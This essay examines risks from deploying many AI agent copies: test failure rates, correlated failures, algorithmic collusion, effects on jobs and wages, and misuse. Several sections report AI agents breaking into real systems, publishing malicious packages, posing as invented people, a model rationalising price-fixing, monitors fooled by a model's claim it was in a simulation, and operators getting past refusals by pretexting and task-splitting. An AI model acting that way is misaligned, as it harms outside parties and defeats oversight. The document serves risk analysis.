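Memory can be a tighter limit than computation, because a machine has to hold everything an agent has read and written during a long task. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that over 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from text the models have already processed. Rereading this text takes little computation, but storing it takes a lot of memory.

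Epoch AI's index of hardware capacity, which takes memory into account, shows that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). The index can overstate real performance. When Epoch tested Nvidia's GB300 chip with the model Kimi K3, the chip handled only about half the predicted work, according to a Russian report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

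### How many digital workers a laboratory could run

Another approach starts with the output of a laboratory's computers. In 2025, Epoch AI used OpenAI's hardware and ChatGPT's traffic to estimate that GPT-5 was handling about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that by 240,000 tokens per human working day gives about 80 million workers. Dividing instead by the tokens GPT-5 needed for a day's worth of software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

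A third method compares the computers with a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's hardware amounted to only about 100,000 brains. The gap between 100,000 and 7 million is a good reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

These workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so the estimate did not mean that OpenAI could replace 7 million employees. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch tested the newer models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with four others, on its own staff's work, and that none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

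The hardware, however, is growing quickly. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity to grow about fourfold in 2026, which would increase 7 million workers to 28 million if each still needed the same computation. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates, based on chip memory, that the AI chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models, or billions using efficient open ones.

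A developer can also run fewer copies faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computers. The forecast was for superintelligent systems, but the same trade-off between number and speed applies to human-level ones.

More copies do not always produce proportionately more work. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, summarised in *Economic impact of AI*, that the difficulty of dividing up, coordinating and combining their work may hold back even millions of virtual researchers. A thousand purchasing managers would be little use to one mill, but they could work at a thousand different mills with almost no coordination. Large numbers of copies are therefore most likely to appear in ordinary jobs.

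### Rare failures in large numbers

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the amount of work. If an agent fails seriously once every 100,000 hours on average, one copy working around the clock would go more than 11 years between failures, a record most employers would accept. A company running 30,000 copies would use 720,000 agent-hours a day and should expect about seven serious failures in that time.

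It is also hard to show before deployment that the rate is this low. If a test finds no failures in n hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the hourly failure rate is about 3/n. A developer would therefore need 300,000 hours of testing without a failure to show that the rate was below one failure per 100,000 hours. 30,000 deployed agents would together work that many hours in ten hours.

Some agents have failed far more often than this in tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

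In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages telling other agents how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, so the 8% is less reliable than the same result from 122 independent runs would be.

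Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives figures that look much better. After the Hugging Face breach, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, in three separate incidents:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and extracted log-in details and production data.
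- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used details from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained in September that this happened because the AI agent used to search the transcripts had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried to abandon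 the task, but the command did not work. It then broke into an outside machine and stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to read, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the rate in the first review. The rates differ almost entirely because of which transcripts were searched, since the first pass found no sign of internet access in 98% of the larger collection. A customer could not use either number as a failure rate.

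### Why test rates do not carry over

A more useful figure is how often a model fails once it is in a dangerous situation. Anthropic built a simulated version of Mythos 5's exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

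Suppose one task in 100,000 puts a deployed agent in a comparable position. Ten million tasks a day would include 100 such cases, and a model that fails in 30% of them would fail 30 times a day. The 30% failure rate is a rough estimate from Anthropic's test, but no laboratory test can measure how often these cases arise, because that depends on what customers ask for and how they set up their systems.

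Failures are likely to be less common in ordinary use, where few customers tell an agent to break into a computer. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of its instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Anthropic likewise ran its models without the usual filters, and found that the filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked the first three attacks.

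But tests can also make a model look safer than it is. They cover only the situations that someone thought of. Anthropic, for example, had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. In the simulated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was not real, so it is unclear what they would do if they believed it was real.

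In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty set-up, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that the models had been reckless. When researchers strengthened the evidence that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A correctly configured test would have prevented the damage but left this tendency in place, and a customer's equally faulty set-up might then expose it.

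### One model in a thousand mills

Suppose copies of one model run a thousand steel mills, and each mill has a 0.1% chance per day of a mistake serious enough to stop its furnaces. On average, one mill stops per day. If the mistakes are independent, ten or more mills should stop on the same day about once in 25,000 years. If the mistakes all come from a fault that every copy shares, all thousand mills stop together, on average once every 1,000 days.

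The average is the same in both cases, but customers can replace one mill's steel far more easily than a thousand mills'. In a correlated failure, many copies fail in the same way at the same time because they share one model. Even if only a tenth of the failures came from shared faults, all the mills would stop together about once every 27 years.

Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 gives a small example. In four runs of one exercise, each started fresh, the model met the same confusing name and made the same mistake, attacking the same real company. Copies of one system running a thousand mills would not always face identical circumstances, but they would all read the same new safety regulation or the same misprinted price index.

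Shared judgement can do harm even without a dramatic fault. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled firms choosing among the same job applicants. Each firm could use its own fallible assessor or a more accurate algorithm that its rivals could also use. They showed that every firm may do better by switching to the algorithm, yet the firms may make worse hires overall once all have switched. This is because a firm with its own assessor can pick up a good applicant whom another has misjudged, while firms that share an algorithm all misjudge the same people.

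The mills' scrap dealers would be in the same position as those applicants. If ten independent managers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest dealer, the chance that all ten reject him is one in 10 billion. If all ten mills use one model that assesses the dealer in the same way, there is a 10% chance that they all reject him and he has nowhere else to sell.

Using one copy to check another has the same weakness. Suppose each copy overlooks 1% of dangerous orders. Two independent checks would let through one dangerous order in 10,000, but two copies that overlook the same orders would let through one in 100. In a related failure, new monitors that Anthropic was testing, which read models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, designed to block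 actions as they happened, caught the behaviour reliably.

### Price-fixing and panics

The mills' systems also compete with one another, but they might learn to avoid undercutting each other's prices. Suppose two mills each make €10 million a month while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it makes €16 million that month, but its rival then cuts prices too, and each makes €4 million a month from then on. The mill that undercuts gains €6 million in the first month and loses €6 million every month afterwards. Two systems that give enough weight to future profits could therefore keep prices high without exchanging a message.

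Emilio Calvano and colleagues observed this behaviour in simple learning programs (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). The programs learned by trial and error to set prices in a simulated market and could not communicate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both gradually returned to high prices. The programs needed very long training in a stable market, which real firms seldom have.

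Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave pricing decisions to agents based on GPT-4, and the agents quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level. Innocuous-looking changes to the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. A mill owner who asked for healthy long-run profits might not realise that this could lead to collusion. Anthropic mentions a business test in which a newer model, Claude Fable 5, went further and rationalised fixing prices, which it had earlier called unethical.

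Some evidence also comes from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one appeared to have adopted pricing software, but rose by about 28% if both had. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so their study is less conclusive than an experiment. If the mills behaved similarly, competition authorities would struggle to prove an agreement, because the systems might never have made one.

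Agents can also disrupt a market without earning anything from it. Suppose scrap dealers supply a million tonnes a day and each of the thousand mills buys 1,000 tonnes. If one nervous manager orders an extra week's supply, demand that day rises by 0.7%. If a misleading report makes every system do the same, together they order an extra seven days of the world's supply. The price jumps, and the systems may treat the jump as confirmation that scrap is running out.

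Suppose that when the price rises by one percentage point, the systems react in a way that raises it by a further k points. An initial rise of one point then grows to 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. Suppose also that k is proportional to the share of mills that one model runs, and is 0.9 when it runs them all. The original rise then grows by about 10% if the model runs a tenth of the mills, nearly doubles if it runs half, and grows tenfold if it runs them all. A trial in a hundred mills could therefore look harmless and be a poor guide to what would happen in a thousand.

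Financial markets have already had cascades in which much simpler programs, each following its own rules, did damage in combination. On 6 May 2010, for example, American share prices fell sharply and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators found that an automated program selling $4.1 billion of share-index contracts had helped set off the fall. At one point, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while buying only about 200 more than they sold.

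*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts such problems by the agents' aims. Agents with the same aim may fail to coordinate, agents with different aims may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. An experiment in the report shows that individually competent agents can still fail to coordinate. Language models trained on different driving conventions had to make way for an emergency vehicle, and they failed to coordinate in more than three-quarters of trials. Models without the special training rarely failed.

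### Variety, staged release and repair

One remedy for correlated failure is to use different models. AISI's results give this some support, since five of its seven models took no unsanctioned actions on the same challenge. But different models may share more weaknesses than one would expect, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Agents with different habits may also coordinate badly, as the driving experiment suggests. Several models would still be safer for the mills than one, but models from two suppliers would protect them much less than two independent managers would.

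Another remedy is to release a new version gradually. If ten mills try it first and all ten order the wrong alloy, the other 990 can keep the old version. This works well for frequent faults but less well for rare ones. Ten copies running for a 30-day month accumulate only 7,200 hours, which gives about a 7% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours. A 95% chance of seeing it in the same month would take more than 400 mills. Even then, the trial would miss a fault triggered only by an embargo, unless one happened that month.

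A developer can repair a shared fault in every copy at once, which is the best reply to worries about such faults. Retraining a thousand human managers would take months, and some would ignore the new instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later without having to correct each conversation separately. In this respect, a thousand mills run by one model could be safer over several years than a thousand mills with separate human managers, who each have to learn from their own accidents.

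Correcting a faulty model does not always undo the damage it has done. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally, and technicians had to fix them by hand. At the mills, a corrected model could stop ordering the wrong alloy within minutes, but the owners would still have a thousand contracts to cancel and perhaps a thousand damaged furnaces. A developer also has to find a fault before correcting it, and Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August.

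## Jobs, wages and the speed of economic change

If copies of one model ran a thousand mills, a thousand purchasing managers would lose their jobs, even if no copy ever ordered the wrong alloy. AI can disrupt the economy by doing what its owners want, and they have a strong financial reason to replace workers. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the companies racing to build AGI hope to capture a large part of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour.

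### Three claims about work

People who warn that AI will take our jobs may mean that some jobs will disappear, that average wages will fall, or that the labour share will fall towards zero. The labour share is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital.

Jobs can disappear while wages rise. Around 1900, roughly 40% of American workers were in farming. Fewer than 2% are today, and average wages buy several times as much as they did then. Rising wages can also coincide with a collapse in the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Suppose a country earns €100 billion a year and pays €60 billion of it to workers. If AI raises its income to €1,000 billion and total wages to €120 billion, workers earn twice as much, but their share drops from 60% to 12%.

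Falling wages are the most direct threat to living standards, while a falling labour share matters more for public finances and workers' political influence.

### Tasks and jobs

Economists usually analyse automation by task, because a machine rarely takes over a whole job at once. Suppose each order at the mill takes a salesperson four hours of paperwork and one hour with the customer. A hundred orders a week then need 500 hours of human work. If AI does the paperwork, they need only 100 hours, a reduction economists call the displacement effect.

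The productivity effect works in the other direction. Orders now cost less to handle, so the mill can lower its prices and sell more steel, and each extra order requires a salesperson to spend an hour with a customer. But the mill would need 500 orders a week to keep all the sales staff busy, and demand for steel is unlikely to grow fivefold. Most of the staff would have to find work elsewhere. They might well succeed, since customers who pay less for steel have more to spend on other things, some of which need people to produce them.

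The effect on workers depends on which tasks machines cannot do and how much demand for those tasks grows. Past automation left many such tasks, but a human-level AGI would leave far fewer, mainly physical work and work that customers prefer a person to do.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) turned this reasoning into a model of the whole economy. They rank tasks by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the computation a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one is of limited use without more of the others.

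Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as

K/L > Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour and with machines able to do 61% of tasks. At that level of capital, the condition fails once machines can do 82% of tasks. Too few tasks then remain that only people can do, so some people have to do work that machines do equally well, and they can earn no more than it would cost to use the machines instead.

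Wages start to fall well before that point. If capital stayed fixed, they would peak when machines could do about 58% of tasks. At 80%, wages would be 56% lower than at the start of the simulation, although output would be 31% higher.

Capital does not stay fixed, however. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people invest in more of them, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a race in which automation tends to pull wages down and the accumulation of capital pushes them up. The result depends on how quickly the set of human-only tasks shrinks. Putting the values from the simulations into Korinek and Suh's long-run formulas gives these results:

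| Yearly fall in the share of human-only tasks | Wage growth per year | Output growth per year | Labour share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% | Towards zero |
| 20% | None, after a collapse | 18% | Towards zero |

The very high growth rates come from the model's assumptions about how productive machines are, so the table is not a forecast. It does show that automation can be good for wages up to a certain speed and ruinous beyond it. In the last row, wages end up nearly two-thirds below where they started. In the 15% row, wages rise but the labour share still vanishes. (Korinek and Suh's text gives a labour share of one for this case, which looks like a slip, since wages growing at 6% can't keep up with output growing at 18%.)

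The table assumes that there will always be harder tasks that only people can do. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation where machines take 20 years to learn every task, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are over. If machines take five years instead, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse there too, but start growing again around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce.

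Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. If a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, even slow automation eventually removes labour's advantage. In a simulation of this case, wages peak after about ten years. A society could still keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as judge or priest.

The basic model has only one kind of household, which does all the work and owns all the capital, so it grows richer even when its wages collapse. A real purchasing clerk who owns no shares would not have that capital income to make up for lost wages.

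### How the cost of an AI worker caps a wage

Suppose a copy of the mill's system costs €12 an hour to run and takes an hour and a half to do what the clerk does in an hour. Someone also has to check the result, which costs €3. Replacing an hour of the clerk's work therefore costs the mill

12 × 1.5 + 3 = €21

If the clerk earns €30 an hour, the mill can save money by replacing her unless she accepts €21. If the running cost falls to €4, the cap on her wage falls to €9. With a legal minimum wage of €13, no pay cut could then save her job, so the result would be unemployment instead of lower pay. If no software can do a crane driver's work, his wage has no such cap, but displaced clerks might train as crane drivers and compete for his job.

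The cap can also rise. If other companies bid up the price of computing until a copy costs €20 an hour, replacing the clerk costs €33, and she keeps her job at €30.

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist and member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, considers the extreme case of this argument in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that some finite amount of computing can do any kind of work and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He calls work a "bottleneck" if, without more of it, either the economy stops growing or the price of that work soars. Energy production and logistics are likely examples. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, is "supplementary", because growth can continue without more of it.

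Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. If all work is of this kind, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People and computers no longer multiply each other's output, but simply add to it. A worker whose skills take c units of computing to reproduce earns A × c, however rich the economy becomes. The labour share is H ÷ (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows.

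Restrepo's own figures suggest that this limit is some way off. He puts the world's present computing power at 10²¹ operations a second, and the computing power equivalent to one human worker at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, four billion workers are equivalent to about 4,000 times the world's present computing power. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate measured by Epoch AI, it would match the workforce in about nine years, and the labour share would then be one half. At the higher figure, this would take about 16 years. Both calculations assume that AGI can already do everything.

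In an article on Restrepo's work, Fortune (2026) explained that AI would leave most human jobs alone because they are not important enough to replace. But in the model, people keep these supplementary jobs only if they earn less than the computing needed to replace them would cost.

However, Restrepo also shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce everything as they used to, and earn their old wages. Wages can still collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because it treats equipment differently. Restrepo's workers need only their own skills to recreate the old economy, while Korinek and Suh's begin with plenty of capital, and the return on it roughly triples once machines can do everything. Steelworkers who left for an AGI-free zone would have to pay that higher rate for a furnace.

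Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other finite resources matter, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of some of them, such as energy. His guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, so many individuals could still lose.

### Why speed matters

A gradual fall in employment can happen mostly through retirement and ordinary job changes. Suppose 5% of clerks leave the occupation each year and employers come to need only half as many. If employers stop hiring, they can reach that level in about 14 years without dismissing anyone. To get there in two years, they would have to dismiss about 40% of the original workforce.

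Households and governments have made commitments that assume slow change. A clerk with 20 years left on her mortgage borrowed expecting her salary to continue. Retraining as a nurse takes years, while most American states pay unemployment benefit for at most 26 weeks. Governments also lose revenue just as more people need help. If a country taxes wages at 35% and profits at 20%, moving €100 billion from wages to profits costs it €15 billion a year. It could change its tax rates, but passing and enforcing a new tax law takes time.

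Restrepo describes two ways the transition could go. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each task only when doing so becomes worth the cost, and wages change smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and companies lack only a method, they automate a task as soon as someone works out how, and some workers' pay drops suddenly. A developer that has just trained a human-level AGI would already own enough chips to run a great many copies, which makes a sudden transition more plausible.

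*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated the sudden arrival of AI workers in a small labour market where firms can hire them at 70% of the human wage. When the AI workers arrived, unemployment was 8.3 percentage points higher than in the same market without AI, and in the next period it was 9.1 points higher. The gap narrowed to 2.9 points by the middle of the run as firms expanded and rehired people, but widened to 4.5 points by the end.

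About 94% of the dismissed workers eventually found another job. Banning dismissals reduced the loss of human employment from 12.2 jobs to 5.0, in a market that began with 250 positions. Some loss remained because AI workers applied for jobs several times as often as people and still won many of the new openings. These figures depend on the simulation's settings, but the pattern is a warning that a government that planned for the average rise in unemployment would be unprepared for the peak.

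### Young workers in the payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence so far of an effect on employment. It uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect, then compares employment in the more and less exposed ones.

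They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

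About half of the 19% comes from growth in other occupations, and most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, so the figure is not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Base pay hardly responded. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

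In their accompanying summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive and say they can't establish how much AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before people widely used generative AI.

#### The case for remote work

The main rival explanation is that working from home makes it harder to supervise and teach beginners. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tests this using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The same occupations tend to be exposed to both AI and remote work (rank correlation 0.77), so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

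When Lambert and Schindler considered occupations' exposure to AI and to remote work separately, each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, comparing occupations two standard deviations apart in that exposure. When they considered the two together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and often became statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

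Other findings also suggest that factors besides AI have weakened the job market for new workers. Economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University (2026). David Deming of Harvard told OPB in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall in junior hiring seemed to begin about six months before ChatGPT's release. Federal Reserve researchers estimated that remote work could explain up to 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, Fortune (2026) reported.

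Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work and has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. They note that the relative position of exposed young workers had returned to about its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall did not merely reverse a pandemic boom.

Lambert and Schindler measure the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025, and say they have not ruled out large effects of AI on labour markets. The payroll study measures how many people have jobs and covers another half-year, when AI was more capable. Remote work probably explains much of the early decline. AI may be responsible for more of the recent widening, but neither study can yet separate the two effects with confidence.

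#### The wider labour market

American graduates aged 22 to 27 had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in March 2026, compared with 4.2% for all workers and 3.1% for graduates of all ages, according to Fortune. Conversable Economist's *The Job Market for Recent College Graduates* (2026) fairly describes this as a change but not a job apocalypse.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are much more exposed to AI, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. This is a good argument against blaming AI for youth unemployment in general, but a weaker one against the payroll study. That study compares young workers with other young workers, so a slump that hit all of them equally would not produce a gap between them.

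AI is already widely used, but it has not yet replaced workers on a large scale. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers used it. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. But workers were mostly using AI as a tool in their own jobs, so the Danish results are weak evidence about the effects of an agent that can do the whole job.

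A fall in junior hiring could do damage that takes years to appear. *What is really happening to jobs?* (Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal, 2026) cites other research that found similar effects on young workers in America and Britain. If the mill stops training junior buyers because software does their work, it saves money now, but in ten years it may have nobody who knows enough about buying scrap to notice when the software is wrong.

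### A fictional crisis in 2028

In February 2026 Citrini Research, which sells analysis to investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the story, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak. No AI system turns against people or escapes their control.

The crisis develops in a loop:

1. Companies replace office workers with AI, and their profits rise.
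2. The displaced workers spend less, and people who still have jobs save more because they fear they will be next.
3. Companies that depend on this spending lose sales.
4. They cut costs by buying more AI and dismissing more workers.

The trouble then spreads to finance. Software companies default on their loans because customers can build their own programs, and well-paid professionals struggle to pay mortgages that once looked safe. News reports linked the memo to a fall in the shares of software and payment companies, though share prices seldom fall for a single reason.

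This threat model is easier to relate to than the paperclip maximiser, because every step involves something companies and households already do. Its weak point is the claim that lost wages mean lost spending. The money a mill saves on clerks goes to its shareholders, its customers or the suppliers of its AI, who can spend or invest it. Total spending falls only if they hold on to more of it than the clerks would have. If clerks would have spent €90 of every €100 and shareholders spend €50, there is a gap of €40, which new investment, lower interest rates or government payments could fill.

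In a published reply, the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that a lasting slump would require very fast adoption, almost complete replacement of workers and no effective response from governments. It also argued that a rush to automate would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks, which is the rising wage cap in the clerk example.

These replies make a slump on this scale unlikely by default, but they rely on governments and investors reacting in time. If office work disappeared over two years, spending could fall before a legislature agreed on how to replace it. Payroll data to June 2026 show slower hiring of young people but no general wave of layoffs, so the loop has not visibly started.

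### How large the effect could be

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, predicted that AI would raise productivity by at most about 0.66% in total over ten years. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by savings of about 14% on those tasks gives 0.66%.

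That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it relied on studies of much weaker systems. Automating every exposed task at the same cost saving would raise the total to nearly 3%, and a human-level AGI would affect far more than 20% of tasks. His method is still useful, because anyone who predicts explosive economic growth has to say what share of tasks AI will take over, how much cheaper it will make them, and by when.

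Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question the timing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that economic effects depend on how quickly organisations change as well as on what AI can do. When electric motors replaced steam engines, factories gained little until their owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around the motors, which took decades. At the mill, somebody would have to decide who is liable for a bad contract, connect the system to 20-year-old accounting software, and persuade the bank to accept the system's instructions.

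A human-level AGI might avoid some of these delays. By definition, it could do the job of a person working remotely, and companies already know how to hire such people. If it could use the same screens as a clerk, a company would not need to redesign its accounting software. The slow effects of AI so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the systems are not yet good enough. An employer has little reason to replace a freelancer with an agent that completes 16% of freelance projects to a professional standard. If agents became reliable and companies still took many years to use them, that would favor Narayanan and Kapoor's view over the simpler explanation.

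Holden Karnofsky thinks mass unemployment is a real concern but not the main one. In Cold Takes, he says that if unemployment were the biggest danger from AI, he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries. He argues that civilisation has survived world wars and enormous changes in how people live without coming close to collapse, so he prefers to focus on dangers that could matter for billions of years, such as AI systems that cooperate to defeat humanity.

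His ranking is reasonable when comparing a recession with extinction. But economic disruption could begin before AI reaches human level in every respect, and it could make the larger dangers harder to manage. A government dealing with 10% unemployment and falling tax revenue would have less money and attention for supervising AI. A mill that had dismissed its purchasing staff would find it harder to switch off its AI system.

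## People using AGI labour to harm others or seize power

A mill manager who wants to sell weak steel as strong steel needs a technician to falsify the test results, a clerk to issue the certificates, and a salesperson to lie to customers. Any of them might refuse or warn a buyer. If copies of one obedient AGI do all three jobs, the manager needs nobody else's consent. This can happen even if the AGI is aligned with its user, because the harm comes from what the user wants.

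### Skill, willingness and silence

Many harmful projects need people who are both skilled enough and willing to carry them out. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that few people are both. Someone able to make a biological weapon has usually trained for years and has a career to lose, while the people who most want to kill at random seldom have the discipline to learn how. AI labour could give those people the skills they lack.

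Accomplices may also report the crime. Suppose a fraud needs 20 people for a year, and each has a 5% chance of going to the police. The chance that nobody does is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If AGI copies that won't report the fraud replace 18 of the 20 people, that chance rises to about 90%.

But fraud carried out with AI copies can still be discovered. A criminal who rents AI from a company leaves records on that company's computers, and a 60% chance of its staff noticing the fraud would bring the chance of secrecy back down to 36%. A criminal who runs the model on their own machines avoids this risk.

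### Espionage and crime

The best-known early case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002 used the coding agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. If each run lasted four hours and needed ten minutes of the operator's time, one person could keep 24 runs going at once.

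Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by splitting the campaign into tasks that each looked harmless. A human specialist hired on the same pretext might have asked for proof that the work was authorised, such as a contract.

The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported log-in details that did not work, for example, or presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, so 24 runs per person is too optimistic. Anthropic regarded these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outsiders can check little of this account, because the company named no victims and published no technical evidence.

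The obstacle seems to have shrunk since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets resemble those of Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents checked whether security products recognised the group's software and, if so, rewrote it.

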